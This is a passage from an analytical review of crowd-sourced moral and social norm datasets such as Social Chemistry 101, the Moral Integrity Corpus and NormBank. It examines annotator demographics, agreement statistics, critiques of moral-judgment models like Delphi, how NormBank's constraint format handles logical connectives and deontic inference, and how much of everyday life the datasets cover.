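The whole project used 137 workers. Of these, 55% were women, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. The largest age group was people in their thirties (39%), and 44% had a bachelor's degree. Nearly two-thirds had no children, which might matter for the many rules about parents.

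Forbes and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The table gives the significant coefficients, which the paper calls correlations. A positive number means people with more of the characteristic gave higher answers.

| Worker's characteristic | Agreement with the rule | Agreement with the judgment of the action | Cultural pressure | Social judgment |
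|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.070 | 0.104 | – | – |
| Living somewhere more urban | 0.065 | 0.085 | – | – |
| Larger household | 0.059 | 0.080 | – | – |
| Living in a more Democratic state | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.023 | – |
| More education | 0.022 | 0.037 | – | 0.025 |
| Higher income | −0.027 | – | – | – |

Workers' backgrounds had almost no effect on their social judgment labels, as one would expect when workers copy the judgment stated in the rule. Background had more effect on their answers to the two agreement questions, which ask them to guess.

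All these effects are small, and the statistics may make them look more certain than they are. The study's roughly 20,000 breakdowns come from at most 137 people. Forbes and colleagues controlled for the rule or action, but they don't mention controlling for repeated answers from the same person. If they didn't, a few women who habitually chose "over 99%" could produce much of the gender effect.

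The paper's text also doesn't match its table in places. According to the text, women and younger workers chose more favourable social judgments, and workers with higher incomes and social class expected more agreement. The table shows no significant effect of gender or age on social judgment, and no significant effect of class on any measure. Its only income coefficient is negative.

The political variable is based on how the worker's state voted in four national elections. A conservative in California would therefore count as living in a Democratic state, so the study can't show whether conservative and liberal workers answered differently.

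### Guesses about other people

In *Social Chemistry 101*, an agreement label of "75–90%" is one worker's estimate of what a survey might find. The form doesn't specify which people the estimate is about. If men and women have the same population in mind, the question has one true answer for each rule, so systematic differences between their guesses mean that at least one group is wrong.

One reason for errors is that people tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A worker who finds a rule obvious may choose "over 99%" partly because of this effect. Nobody can check the data for it because the form doesn't ask for the worker's own view.

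One more question in the study of 400 rules would have allowed a check of the workers' guesses about how many people agree with a rule. Each of the 50 workers could also have said whether they personally agreed with it. If 30 of the 50 did, and the workers' typical guess was "75–90%", the guess would be too high for that group, since only 60% agreed. A poll of 50 online workers couldn't establish what Americans think, but it could show whether the workers judged one another's views accurately.

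Other researchers do collect both kinds of answer. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* discusses a study in which annotators said whether they found a text offensive and whether they thought others would. It also mentions the Bayesian truth serum, a 2004 method that uses people's beliefs about others' opinions to encourage honest answers.

That paper, *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), comes closest to testing the agreement field. It asks 11 language models the anticipated agreement question and compares their answers with existing ones from 100 of Social Chemistry 101's annotators, broken down by demographic group. But both sets of answers are guesses about public opinion, so a model could match the annotators perfectly and share all their mistakes. Comparing the guesses with a poll on the same rules would be more informative, but no such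 comparison seems to have been published.

The problem is worse for global consensus in the Moral Integrity Corpus, because American workers were guessing at worldwide opinion and hardly agreed with each other (alpha of 0.10). Both fields can help to find rules that a worker considered controversial, but they cannot establish that a rule has majority support.

### How often NormBank's conditions hold up

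Ziems and colleagues didn't report agreement between annotators for NormBank. They reasoned that the task is creative, so two workers could invent different but equally good conditions for the same behaviour. Instead, they asked outside raters to judge a sample of the human-written records.

| What the raters checked | Unit | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible: all the constraints can be true together | Set of constraints | 82.5% |
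| Correct: the norm label is accurate under these constraints | Set of constraints | 55.0% |
| Normative: the constraint helps to express a human rule or expectation | Constraint | 72.9% |
| Relevant: the constraint relates to the norm and isn't redundant | Constraint | 81.7% |

The 55% figure matters most because a norm label that is wrong under its own conditions would mislead anyone who relied on it.

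Ziems and colleagues attribute disagreements about correctness to differences in what people know and believe. One annotator, probably familiar with the Cambodian tradition Pithi Srang Preah, recorded that it is normal for Cambodians to honour their ancestors on Cambodian New Year. Another person, who didn't know the tradition, marked this as unexpected. If most disagreements were like this one, the score would understate how accurate the records are, because the raters would be mistaken.

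The example is convincing, but it can't be typical. By the paper's count, only 24% of norms mention attributes such as age, religion or country. Even if raters wrongly rejected every one of these norms, that would explain only 24 of the 45 percentage points that failed, leaving 21 unexplained, assuming that the sample resembles the whole dataset. The real contribution is surely smaller, because many of these conditions are about age, and raters need no special knowledge to say what people expect of a child.

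Some of the failures have a simpler cause, which is that the constraints contradict each other. Raters found this in 17.5% of situations. For example, someone can't be both a child and an adult, whatever the rater's culture. A label for an impossible situation can hardly be accurate, so contradictions could account for as many as 17.5 of the 45 points. Paying workers for each extra constraint probably made contradictions more common.

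Ziems and colleagues' explanation covers age, profession and worldview as well as culture. A rater who has never worked in a darkroom might well misjudge what a technician does there. The instructions to be creative would make this more common, since unusual circumstances are harder to check. Consistent with this, raters accepted 61.1% of the situations written by one version of GPT-3, which Ziems and colleagues found more conventional. The boundaries between the labels probably cause disagreement too. If a worker labels a behaviour "expected" and a rater considers it merely "okay", the record fails, although both would be happy to see the behaviour.

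A direct test would compare the pass rate of norms that mention identity with that of the rest, and ask raters to distinguish "this is wrong" from "I don't know". Until someone does this, it is hard to reconcile the paper's statement that a majority can agree on the answer to each of its norms with the finding that a majority of raters endorsed 55% of the norms in the sample.

### From recorded opinions to verdicts

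Even perfect agreement among annotators wouldn't settle whether a machine should apply their opinions to everybody else. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that it shouldn't. They mainly criticize Delphi, the model that judged yelling inappropriate. Its training data combined five earlier datasets, including Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories.

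Talat and colleagues accept that a collection of moral judgments could describe what a population thinks. Such a description can contain contradictions, because people disagree. But a model that answers questions about new cases has to produce a verdict, which ranks some ways of acting above others. The model therefore prescribes conduct even if its builders only meant to describe opinion.

Training in effect averages conflicting labels into one verdict. Talat and colleagues object that an average of existing opinions can't replace the debate through which people change their moral views. An average taken early in a successful protest movement, for example, would have treated the protesters as outliers. At best, the model reproduces the views of a particular group at a particular time. Where the source datasets describe their annotators, most identify as white and American. People also can't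 hold the model responsible for a bad verdict.

Critics also object that Delphi's data mix different kinds of judgment. Drinking soy milk when you are allergic to soy is bad for you, but it isn't immoral. Structured fields partly address this, since Social Chemistry 101 lets workers mark a rule as advice. But Delphi learned from pairs of a situation and a judgment, without separate fields for the kind of rule or the expected agreement. The criticism is strongest when someone uses the judgments without the other fields.

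*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the critique, discusses the diversity of annotators at greater length. It points out that a person's demographic group is an imperfect guide to their moral views. A later study of how annotators judge YouTube comments, *That is Unacceptable* (2025), supports this point, finding that people of the same gender or generation had widely varying moral profiles.

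Ziems and colleagues cited the 2021 critique in explaining why they asked Moral Integrity Corpus workers about their politics and moral foundations. The 25% of workers who leaned conservative wrote 22% of the annotations, and Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that the pool is mostly liberal. Users can account for this imbalance, which they cannot do with Social Chemistry 101's state-level figures.

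Their main reply is that the rules describe views and have no authority. They present global consensus and violation severity as the fields that make each rule's subjectivity explicit, but these two labels have the lowest alphas. Each records one person's subjective impression, either of how contested the rule is or of how serious it is to break the rule.

The reply also applies better to the dataset than to its uses. Ziems and colleagues planned to use the corpus to train a penalty model that would discourage a chatbot from giving immoral responses. Whoever builds that model has to decide which rules count, and the decision affects the chatbot's users. Ziems and colleagues do suggest that experts should handle moderation and allow for political differences, so it would at least be clear who made the decision.

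Ziems and colleagues defend NormBank in a similar way, citing its neutral labels and user agreement. They collected political and moral surveys from all annotators and released them with the data. They also propose that people affected by a norm should control how others audit it. This proposal does more to answer the objection than neutral wording does, because it would give those people a right to dispute the record. But it is advice to future users, and the schema has no field for a challenge.

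### Disagreement in newer datasets

More training doesn't make disagreement disappear. For the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, Trager and colleagues gave 27 undergraduates two months of lectures, discussion and practice. They then chose five to do most of the work, partly because these five agreed well with others. At least three people labelled each comment. Even so, agreement on most foundations was low by Fleiss's kappa, a measure similar to alpha. It became medium to high after an adjustment for rare labels. With two possible answers, the adjusted score is:

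2 × (share of matching answers) − 1

The two workers in the sanctity example gave the same answer for 88% of rules, so their score would rise from about 0.33 to 0.76. Both figures are accurate, but they suit different purposes. The workers agreed mostly on rules that have nothing to do with sanctity. They agreed on only four of the 16 rules that at least one of them marked, and this is the agreement that matters to someone studying sanctity.

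Trager and colleagues warn that pushing annotators to agree can hide real variation in moral views. They encouraged their annotators to be consistent without ignoring their own beliefs, although selecting people partly for agreement works against preserving that variation. They also found that models adapted to individual annotators did modestly better, especially for those who often disagreed with the majority. So at least some of the disagreement was consistent enough to predict, which careless mistakes would not be.

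Familiarity with a project's definitions also increases agreement. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people judged whether passages of text were moralising. The three experts, who had worked on the project for at least a year, agreed with one another more than the two student assistants did. The students' labels were closer to those of language models. Agreement among experts is good evidence that they can apply a definition, but it doesn't show whether the public would consider the same passages moralising.

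People often agree more about the facts of a case than about how to judge it. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 dilemmas. Their kappa was 0.92 for what would benefit the person described, but only about 0.32 to 0.36 for which action was preferable. Annotators in *That is Unacceptable* also agreed more about what YouTube users intended than about which messages were unacceptable. *VideoNorms* (2025), a dataset of scenes from American and Chinese television, reports agreement as high as 0.89 and 0.95 on whether a character follows or breaks a norm. But it counts only cases where the raters had already agreed on the norm, and that agreement is often difficult to reach.

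Reply alignment in the Moral Integrity Corpus has an alpha of only 0.27, lower than that of care or loyalty. By this pattern it should be one of the more reliable labels, because annotators judge whether two texts agree, not whether either is right. But deciding whether "I smoke it to relax" conflicts with a rule about harmful substances evidently takes some moral judgment too.

One way to handle disagreement is to keep it in the data. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) presents 2,200 combinations of an image and an action, with several people's judgments of each. Annotators differed on about half of them. The dataset separates the unanimous cases from those with two different verdicts, such as a case that four people called okay and one called wrong. A user can then test a model on the clear cases without treating the others as clear.

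The same approach would suit the scales in a norm schema. Suppose all 50 workers estimate that about half of people accept one rule. For another rule, 25 workers choose "5–25%" and 25 choose "75–90%". The averages are about the same, but the workers agree that the first rule is controversial and disagree about whether the second is popular or fringe. Social Chemistry 101 can separate these cases for the 400 rules in its special study, but not for the many rules that have only one breakdown.

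## Which logical combinations the fields can express

A program could combine records incorrectly even if annotators agreed on every label. NormBank is the only one of the three founding datasets whose conditions a program can separate and recombine, because Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus leave conditions inside their sentences. NormBank's format works very well for AND, OR and NOT within one norm, but much less well when a norm depends on order, number or several people, or when two norms apply to the same case.

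### AND, OR and "is not"

Most people sleep at night, but night-shift workers sleep by day. Whether "sleep" is expected behaviour in an apartment therefore depends on two conditions.

| Is it night? | Does the person work nights? | Is sleeping expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |

To enter this in NormBank, a worker writes one list of constraints for each "yes" in the last column and joins the lists by OR:

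(time of day is night ∧ role is not night-shift worker) ∨ (time of day is not night ∧ role is night-shift worker)

The same method works for any number of conditions and any pattern of answers, because each list describes exactly one row of the table. The form's "never" and "always" boxes cover the tables whose last column is all "no" or all "yes". The form therefore passes the connective test, because with a fixed vocabulary of constraints it can express any condition that is either true or false.

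It could not do this without "is not". AND and OR are not enough for all logic, although Ziems and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that in theory they are. If a formula contains only AND and OR, making another of its conditions true can never turn the formula from true to false. But in the first two rows of the table, learning that someone works nights changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Most exceptions work like this, so a dataset about exceptions needs negation more than most datasets do. The mistake doesn't harm the data, because the form has an "is not" relation.

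A worker can sometimes avoid "is not" by listing the alternatives. If the noise level must be quiet, moderate or loud, "noise is not loud" means the same as "noise is quiet OR noise is moderate". This doesn't work for roles, because a waiter can also be a parent, so "role is parent" doesn't rule out waiters. It also doesn't work for conditions that workers make up, such as "limousine rules is not 'forbids smoking'" in one of the paper's examples, because nobody has listed all the other rules a limousine might have.

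The form's connectives apply only to conditions. A NormBank behaviour is a single phrase with a single label, so there is no place for an OR between two behaviours. Guests at a potluck dinner, for example, ought to bring a main dish or a dessert:

O(main dish ∨ dessert)

Two "expected" records would require a guest to bring both dishes, while two "okay" records would allow the guest to bring neither. A worker could enter "bring a main dish or a dessert" as one behaviour, but a program would then have to interpret the phrase to determine that a cake is enough.

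Keeping OR out of behaviours avoids an old puzzle in standard deontic logic, where "You must post the letter" entails "You must post the letter or burn it", because any case in which you post the letter is also a case in which you post it or burn it. Few people would accept that inference, and no combination of NormBank records produces it. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) includes the puzzle in its tests.

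### The cost of writing everything as an OR of ANDs

Some simple norms become very long when a worker has to write them as an OR of ANDs. Suppose a child may join a school trip if she has a packed lunch or lunch money, and a raincoat or an umbrella:

(packed lunch ∨ lunch money) ∧ (raincoat ∨ umbrella)

On the form, this takes four lists:

(packed lunch ∧ raincoat) ∨ (packed lunch ∧ umbrella) ∨ (lunch money ∧ raincoat) ∨ (lunch money ∧ umbrella)

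Each further either-or requirement doubles the number of lists, so n requirements take 2ⁿ lists. If the school also requires a phone or an emergency card, a bus ticket or a lift, and a signature from a parent or a guardian, then n = 5 and the worker has to enter 32 lists of five constraints each. That is 160 constraints for a norm that mentions ten things. At $0.18 per constraint, the bonus would be $28.80. The average NormBank norm has 2.63 constraints, so workers rarely attempted anything like this.

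The norm needs at least 32 lists in this arrangement. A child who has exactly one item from each pair must satisfy some list. That list has to require an item from every pair, or a child with neither item from one of the pairs could also satisfy it. It can only require items the first child has, so it must name her exact selection. There are 32 possible selections, and each needs its own list. Negated constraints don't help, because a child with no rain gear at all satisfies "does not have an umbrella".

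Negation can cause the same growth, because the form can negate a single constraint but not a whole list. Suppose a worker has used three lists of two constraints each to describe when a behaviour is unexpected, and now wants to label it "okay" in all other cases. By De Morgan's laws, the worker needs a new list for each way of choosing one constraint from every original list and negating it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 lists. The test question about shrimp did not have this problem because each of its four lists contained only one constraint.

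Ziems and colleagues expected some sets of constraints to become unwieldy, but worried mainly about how much text a language model could read. Current models can easily read 160 short constraints. The greater burden falls on the people who write and maintain them. If the school stopped accepting umbrellas, an editor would have to find and delete 16 of the 32 lists.

A schema can avoid the problem by allowing brackets inside brackets, or by letting workers define a name such as "has lunch" once and use it as a single constraint. NormBank workers can type "has lunch" as a custom value, but the form has nowhere to store the definition, so a program could not determine that lunch money counts.

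### Parts that fit more than one norm

NormBank does fairly well on the reuse test. Its roughly 63,000 distinct constraints appear about 6.5 times each on average. Constraints about age, weather or time of day can be used unchanged in a norm for any setting.

Roles and behaviours are less portable because the menus attach them to places. On the toothbrush form, the field is named "dentists office role", and "patient" is one of its values. If the hospital menu works the same way, a hospital patient is recorded in a different field, and a program can't collect every norm about patients unless it has a link between the two fields. Ziems and colleagues made this easier by linking more than 90% of the settings, environmental conditions, roles and attributes in their taxonomy to entries in the ConceptNet database.

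### Conditions that have no field

Some everyday norms depend on relationships that no combination of NormBank's constraints can express. A worker can usually keep such a norm in the dataset by typing the missing relationship as a phrase, but a program can't use the structure inside the phrase.

Order in time is one such gap. NormBank has fields for the season, the day of the week, the time of day and what else people are doing at that moment, but none for "before" or "after". Cooks should wash their hands after handling raw chicken and before touching the salad. A cook who washes, handles the chicken and then touches the salad has done the same three things in a dangerous order. AND ignores order, so a record with the constraints "has handled chicken" and "has washed hands" fits both this cook and one who follows the rule. A worker could type "has not washed hands since handling chicken",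 which is accurate but works only for chicken.

The format also lacks "every" and "some". At a formal dinner, guests should not start eating until everyone has food:

F(eat | ¬∀x (guest(x) → served(x)))

Eating is forbidden as long as not every guest has been served. A worker could name each guest at a table of four, but the norm applies to tables of any size.

On the form, the category for other people reads "some OTHER PERSON", which suggests that at least one other person must fit the description. This works until somebody adds "is not". In an example from Ziems and colleagues, smoking a cigar in a limousine is okay if, among other things, "OTHER's age bracket is not 'gradeschooler or younger'". There are two ways to read this constraint:

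- ∃x (other(x) ∧ ¬child(x)): at least one other person in the car is not a child.
- ¬∃x (other(x) ∧ child(x)): no other person in the car is a child.

The writer surely meant that no children are in the car, but a program that followed the form's wording literally would allow the cigar next to a toddler as long as another adult was present. Two constraints about OTHER in the same list, such as "role is roommate" and "behaviour is sleeping", are similarly ambiguous because the format doesn't establish that the roommate is the one asleep.

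PERSON is more general, since it stands for anyone who fits the description. Ozeki and colleagues use the rule "All first-year students are required to submit assignments". A NormBank worker could record it by marking "submit assignments" as expected when PERSON's role is first-year student. If Mia is not required to submit assignments, the original rule implies that she is not a first-year student. The NormBank record doesn't imply this, because NormBank's norms allow exceptions and Mia might be a first-year student who is ill. The format can't distinguish "all first-year students" from "first-year students, normally".

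Norms that involve three people are hard to express because each constraint describes only one person. One example is the norm that you shouldn't tell your sister what your brother told you in confidence. A record could include "OTHER's role is brother" and "OTHER's role is sister", but the same two constraints would fit if your sister had confided in you and you were about to tell your brother. The record has no field for who told whom. A breakdown in *Social Chemistry 101* doesn't either, since it identifies only one person who should follow the rule and one who would act.

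Finally, some norms depend on other norms. Piazza and Sabatini give the example of a driver who ought not to double-park and who, if she does so when she ought not to, ought to pay a fine:

O(pay fine | double-park ∧ F(double-park))

The second condition is itself a norm. If the city lifts its ban for a street festival, F(double-park) becomes false and the fine lapses automatically. A NormBank record could include "PERSON's behaviour is double-parking" as a condition, but not the ban, so somebody would have to find and change the record about fines by hand. Many norms of good manners also depend on other norms, such as the norm that people should apologise when they have been rude, whatever the rude act was.

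### The waiter and the soda

The joint-verdict test requires a rule that takes two norms about the same case and gives a verdict. Ziems and colleagues argue that reasoning about norms will not always follow simple compositional logic, and they support this with the example of the waiter who may not drink soda at work:

- okay(drink soda | working)
- okay(drink soda | waiter)
- unexpected(drink soda | waiter ∧ working)

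These norms are consistent. Suppose that everyone may drink soda except waiters on duty, who make up 5% of the people at work at any moment, and that a waiter spends a quarter of their waking hours on duty. Then soda is okay for 95% of people at work and for 75% of a waiter's waking hours. Both general norms are true in typical cases, but a program that combines them would wrongly conclude that a waiter on duty may drink soda.

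The same is true of legality. Drinking wine is legal and driving is legal, but driving after drinking a bottle of wine is not. If Social Chemistry 101 included all three actions, its legality field could record each answer correctly, but no one could calculate the third from the first two alone.

This could mean that norms don't compose, or only that the general norms left out a condition. When people agree that it is okay to drink soda at work, they are probably picturing an office. They would hesitate if the worker were serving the public. With that condition stated, the norms become:

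- okay(drink soda | working ∧ ¬serving customers)
- unexpected(drink soda | working ∧ serving customers)

The verdict on the waiter now follows from a general norm and the fact that waiters on duty usually serve customers. The same norm explains why the barista in NormBank's café should not be drinking coffee, and it probably applies to cashiers too. It also improves on the original example, because a waiter folding napkins an hour before the restaurant opens is working, but few managers would object to the soda.

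However, the new norm also has exceptions. A sommelier may taste wine in front of the guests, and a bartender may accept a drink from a regular.

### Letting the more specific norm win

Default logic can be used to reason with norms whose lists of exceptions are incomplete. A default is a rule that applies unless something known about the case blocks it. The default for soda would be that soda is okay if someone is working and nothing indicates otherwise. *Reasons as Defaults* (Horty, 2007) uses this logic to explain what reasons are and how they support actions. Its defaults have priorities, so a stronger one can defeat a weaker one.

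One natural way to set priorities is to prefer the more specific norm. Piazza and Sabatini give the example of a dog named Fido. Under the general norm, if Fido is a dog, you ought not to kill him. Under the more specific norm, if Fido is a dog and is attacking a child, you ought to kill him. Their method compares the two norms and adds the conditions of the more specific one to the general one as an exception. The general norm then forbids killing Fido unless he is attacking a child, so the two norms no longer conflict.

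Applied to the soda, the method gives:

| Condition | Verdict on soda | Exception added by the method |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Okay | Unless waiter ∧ working |
| Waiter | Okay | Unless waiter ∧ working |
| Waiter ∧ working | Unexpected | None |

A program could do this with NormBank's rows by treating one row as more specific than another if it contains all the other row's constraints and at least one more. But this rule would be the programmer's choice, because Ziems and colleagues don't say which row takes priority when two match the same case.

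The method still depends on someone having written the third norm, and there are far too many combinations for people to check. Twenty yes-or-no conditions form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in total.

In other cases, neither norm is more specific, because neither norm's condition includes the other's. Ziems and colleagues observe that people expect a professional dancer to dance, and that norms in an Islamic cultural context forbid dancing in public with the opposite sex. A professional ballroom dancer performing in such a context matches both norms. Piazza and Sabatini's logic would allow either conclusion separately but not both together. They apply this treatment to Plato's Euthyphro, who ought to prosecute his father for murder and ought not to dishonour him, although prosecuting him would dishonour him.

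The dancer and Euthyphro cases need a priority from some other source, such as the authority of whoever issued the norm. Piazza and Sabatini leave such priorities to future work. In Horty's account, people can derive the priorities themselves through default reasoning, and so can revise them. NormBank would provide little information for this reasoning because its rows don't identify who holds a norm or any authority behind it.

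Preferring the more specific norm could also favor norms with irrelevant constraints. If one worker recorded that customers may drink coffee and another recorded that blonde customers may not, the second norm would override the first for every blonde customer because it has an extra constraint. NormBank's bonus encouraged workers to add constraints, and its raters judged some of them irrelevant. A careful user would have to check that the extra constraint is relevant before letting it decide the verdict.

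### Why some philosophers doubt that norms compose

Moral particularists would draw a more radical conclusion from cases like the waiter's: "working" makes no fixed contribution to the verdict on soda, so a rule of combination has nothing constant to use. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues for particularism from holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, describe particularism as extremely open about which considerations might count as reasons. If almost anything can matter, no list of conditions can be complete. A particularist could still value NormBank as a collection of examples that help people develop judgment, but would not expect to derive new verdicts from it.

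Horty applies his theory of defaults to Dancy's argument, and the soda norms in the table show why such a theory is relevant. "Working" supports drinking soda in an office but not in a restaurant, as holism allows. Yet the verdict in both places follows from general norms written in advance, so holism alone doesn't rule out rules.

Part of the explanation is that a new fact can cancel a reason without outweighing it. Philosophers call this undercutting, and Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, discuss it separately from conflicts between reasons of different weight. In a similar example from Piazza and Sabatini, people ought not to eat with their fingers, except when the meal is asparagus. Asparagus cancels the ban but creates no duty to use one's fingers. A logic that handles exceptions only by finding a stronger opposing norm would fail to capture this.

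Some particularists also accept default reasons, which count unless something undermines them. Vayrynen notes that Dancy thinks some considerations are important more often than others. In *Particularism and Default Reasons*, Vayrynen (2004) argues that if default reasons depend on what is normal, "normal" cannot mean "frequent". A default reason then implies nothing definite about how often it holds, so it gives no special support to particularism.

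That distinction matters for NormBank because its "okay" covers both what people permit and what they expect with moderate probability. "It is okay to drink soda at work" could be a report about most workplaces or a presumption that holds until we learn that the person is serving customers. If most jobs came to involve serving customers, the report would become false, but the presumption might still hold. The record doesn't indicate which one the annotator meant.

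The soda example fits the hidden-condition explanation better than Ziems and colleagues' reading, because adding one condition also explains the barista, but a single example can't settle the general question. A better test would be to collect many reversals from NormBank, ask people to name the missing condition in each, and check whether that condition predicts the verdict in situations they hadn't considered. A particularist would expect the predictions to keep failing. Ziems and colleagues don't report how many reversals their data contain.

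### Treating the labels as obligations and permissions

A program that combines norms also needs to know what their verdicts imply. In standard deontic logic, for example, a duty implies a permission:

O(p) → P(p)

NormBank's "okay" is narrower than P, so a program that searched only "okay" records for what a driver may do would miss stopping at a red light, which is "expected". Counting a behaviour as permitted if it is either "expected" or "okay" solves this.

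That solution is not enough because NormBank's labels cover what is likely or unlikely as well as what is a duty. "Expected" can therefore have either meaning, and the two can conflict.

| Status | Very likely | Very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Wearing clothes at work: expected | Reading a contract in full before signing, where the rules require it: **either label** |
| Optional | Looking at your phone in a queue: expected | Juggling in a queue: unexpected |
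| Forbidden | Driving slightly over the limit on a fast road: **either label** | Robbing a bank: unexpected |

Slight speeding is "expected" under the paper's definitions because it is likely, and also "unexpected" because it is forbidden. The worker has to choose one label, and the record doesn't include the reason for the choice. If the worker chooses "expected", a program will wrongly treat slight speeding as permitted.

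The word "expected" alone doesn't reliably show whether behaviour is likely or whether it is obligatory, and logicians keep these meanings apart. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, point out that an obligation doesn't guarantee that anyone will fulfil it, since people sometimes fail to pay parking fines. A robot needs probabilities to predict what other drivers will do, but it needs to know its duties to decide how to drive.

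Likely acts also combine differently from duties. If a wedding guest must dress up and must bring a gift, then she must do both, according to the standard axioms that Gupta and colleagues list. But suppose she is 90% likely to do each of ten things, independently. Each could reasonably be labelled "expected", but the chance that she does all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Social Chemistry 101 merges duty and permission more openly in its "expected/OK" value, so readers can't infer a duty from that value alone. The cultural pressure field helps to separate the two, but combining it with the judgment may mix the annotator's view with the rule writer's.

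| Inference | Standard deontic logic | NormBank's labels | Social Chemistry 101's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you must do something, you may do it | Valid | Fails if "okay" is taken as "permitted", or if "expected" only means likely | Nothing to infer, because one value covers both |
| If you must do something, you may not leave it undone | Valid | Fails if "expected" only means likely | Fails, because "expected/OK" includes optional acts |
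| If you must do each of two things, you must do both | Valid | Fails for acts that are only likely | Fails, because two acts can each be OK but not together |
| If you may not do something, you are not obliged to do it | Valid | Holds if "unexpected" means forbidden and "expected" means a duty | Holds where "bad" means forbidden |

Ozeki and colleagues tested language models on several of these inferences, including the step from obligation to permission, and found that even the best models were often inconsistent.

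If no NormBank record marks a behaviour as "unexpected", a program might treat that behaviour as permitted. Gupta and colleagues use a programming language that distinguishes failing to prove something from proving that it is false, and they treat an act as permitted when the program can't prove that it must not happen. This is reasonable when the set of rules is complete, but in NormBank it would permit any bad behaviour that no worker thought of.

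Social Chemistry 101 has a related problem with opposites, because its ban on inversions assumes that they are usually trivial. For duties this is correct, because "you must do your chores" and "you must not leave your chores undone" are equivalent:

O(p) ↔ F(¬p)

A program can't work out from the judgment field how an act's opposite would be judged. Driving a friend to the airport is generous, but failing to offer is not "bad". The opposite of an "expected/OK" act can be bad, as with arriving at work on time, or equally OK, as with reading before bed.

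The same scale can express some things that standard deontic logic can't. Someone who buys groceries for a struggling neighbour does more than duty requires, but in that logic this is optional, just like reading before bed. Social Chemistry 101 can record the act as "very good" with "discretionary" pressure, which most people would consider a better description.

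## How much of everyday life the fields cover

How much of everyday life a norm dataset covers depends on how varied its norms are and how well its fields represent them. A million sentences about borrowing lawnmowers would fit a schema designed for them but cover almost none of everyday life, while norms from every part of life might fit their fields badly. The founding papers give figures for both variety and fit, though most of these figures measure something narrower than coverage.

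### Different sentences and different norms

In *Social Chemistry 101*, 260,000 of the 292,000 rules (89%) are unique, even though the average rule has only ten words. The Moral Integrity Corpus contains 99,000 distinct rules among 114,000 annotations. Ziems and colleagues take its low duplicate rate (13%) as a sign that the material is rich.

Both counts appear to be based on wording. Forbes and colleagues' search for "smok" turned up 451 rules, including "It's bad to smoke" and "It's bad for your health to smoke cigarettes". The guidelines barred workers from paraphrasing themselves within one situation, but workers with different situations could still write the same norm in different words. If a judgment and an action each have five common phrasings, a single norm can produce 25 unique rules.

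*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) pooled norms from three cultural benchmarks and used a clustering program to merge those with the same meaning, which halved the set. Social Chemistry 101 might shrink less if its paraphrases were merged, because it is a single collection and separate benchmarks are bound to overlap. Even so, its count of unique rules is an upper limit on the number of norms it contains.

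Workers who graded the rules in Social Chemistry 101 could mark a rule as confusing, vague or low quality and skip it, which they did for 2% of rules. This low rate reflects well on the rules' writers, but they had trained on the format, so it doesn't show what share of everyday norms the format can represent.

Forbes and colleagues' dataset probably has few norms such as how to respond when a friend mentions suicide. Workers could decline to write rules for a situation they marked as unclear, sexually suggestive or disturbing, and the disturbing category includes suicide and abuse. The researchers had also used keywords to filter out the worst posts from r/confessions, one of their two Reddit forums.

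### What people write in about

Social Chemistry 101 takes 62,000 of its 104,000 situations from Reddit, 30,000 from short stories and 12,000 from Dear Abby headlines. The stories are the least dramatic source. In one, a woman decides to wear slippers to protect her feet from somebody's toys. But Forbes and colleagues chose story sentences that were likely to mention two people, which makes the dataset less likely to include norms for people on their own, such as washing your hands in an empty public toilet.

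The Moral Integrity Corpus went through a narrower filter. Ziems and colleagues started with nearly 5 million questions from Reddit's r/AskReddit. They kept a question only if it and its top answer each contained a word from a dictionary of moral terms and a strongly subjective word. About 4%, or 217,700 questions, passed. Three chatbots answered each one, and further filters reduced the 653,100 replies to 93,542. From these, they drew the 38,000 question-reply pairs they annotated. A norm that people discuss without moral vocabulary, such as which side of an escalator to stand on, was unlikely to pass the filter.

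Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young or middle-aged men, but argue that the data is representative with respect to moral foundations theory, because a conversation about marijuana already involves care, liberty and authority. This argument is about kinds of moral concern, and a dataset could balance all six foundations while still omitting everyday situations such as riding an escalator.

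Newer projects have similar trouble with their sources. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) takes dilemmas from a Danish podcast, "Sara og Monopolet", and warns that the editors may prefer entertaining dilemmas to typical ones. The guests, whose discussions supply the reference answers, may also avoid controversial opinions on air. The project deliberately leaves out questions that any Dane could answer. Such norms are hard to collect from any advice forum, because people don't ask about what everyone around them already knows.

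NormBank is better suited to recording obvious norms. Its workers started from a setting and a behaviour, so they had to say when it is okay to read a book on an airplane, a question no passenger would send to an advice column like Dear Abby. However, NormBank covers only its 129 settings, and mostly the behaviours that GPT-3 generated for them.

### What 94% measures

Ziems and colleagues report that about 94% of the constraints in NormBank fitted the SCENE taxonomy, and that 69% used a value from one of its menus. For another 24% or so, workers typed their own value into an existing field, and for about 6% they went outside the taxonomy. "Limousine rules", from the example about smoking a cigar, looks like a field from outside the taxonomy.

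| Part of the scene | Share of constraints with a typed value |
|---|---|
| What else people are doing | 59% |
| A person's attributes | 33% |
| Environment | 27% |
| Roles | 9% |

The differences make sense because a dentist's office has only a few roles, but the people in it could be doing many different things. For the blender norm, a menu of activities might well include "sleeping" but probably not "recording a podcast" or "listening for the baby".

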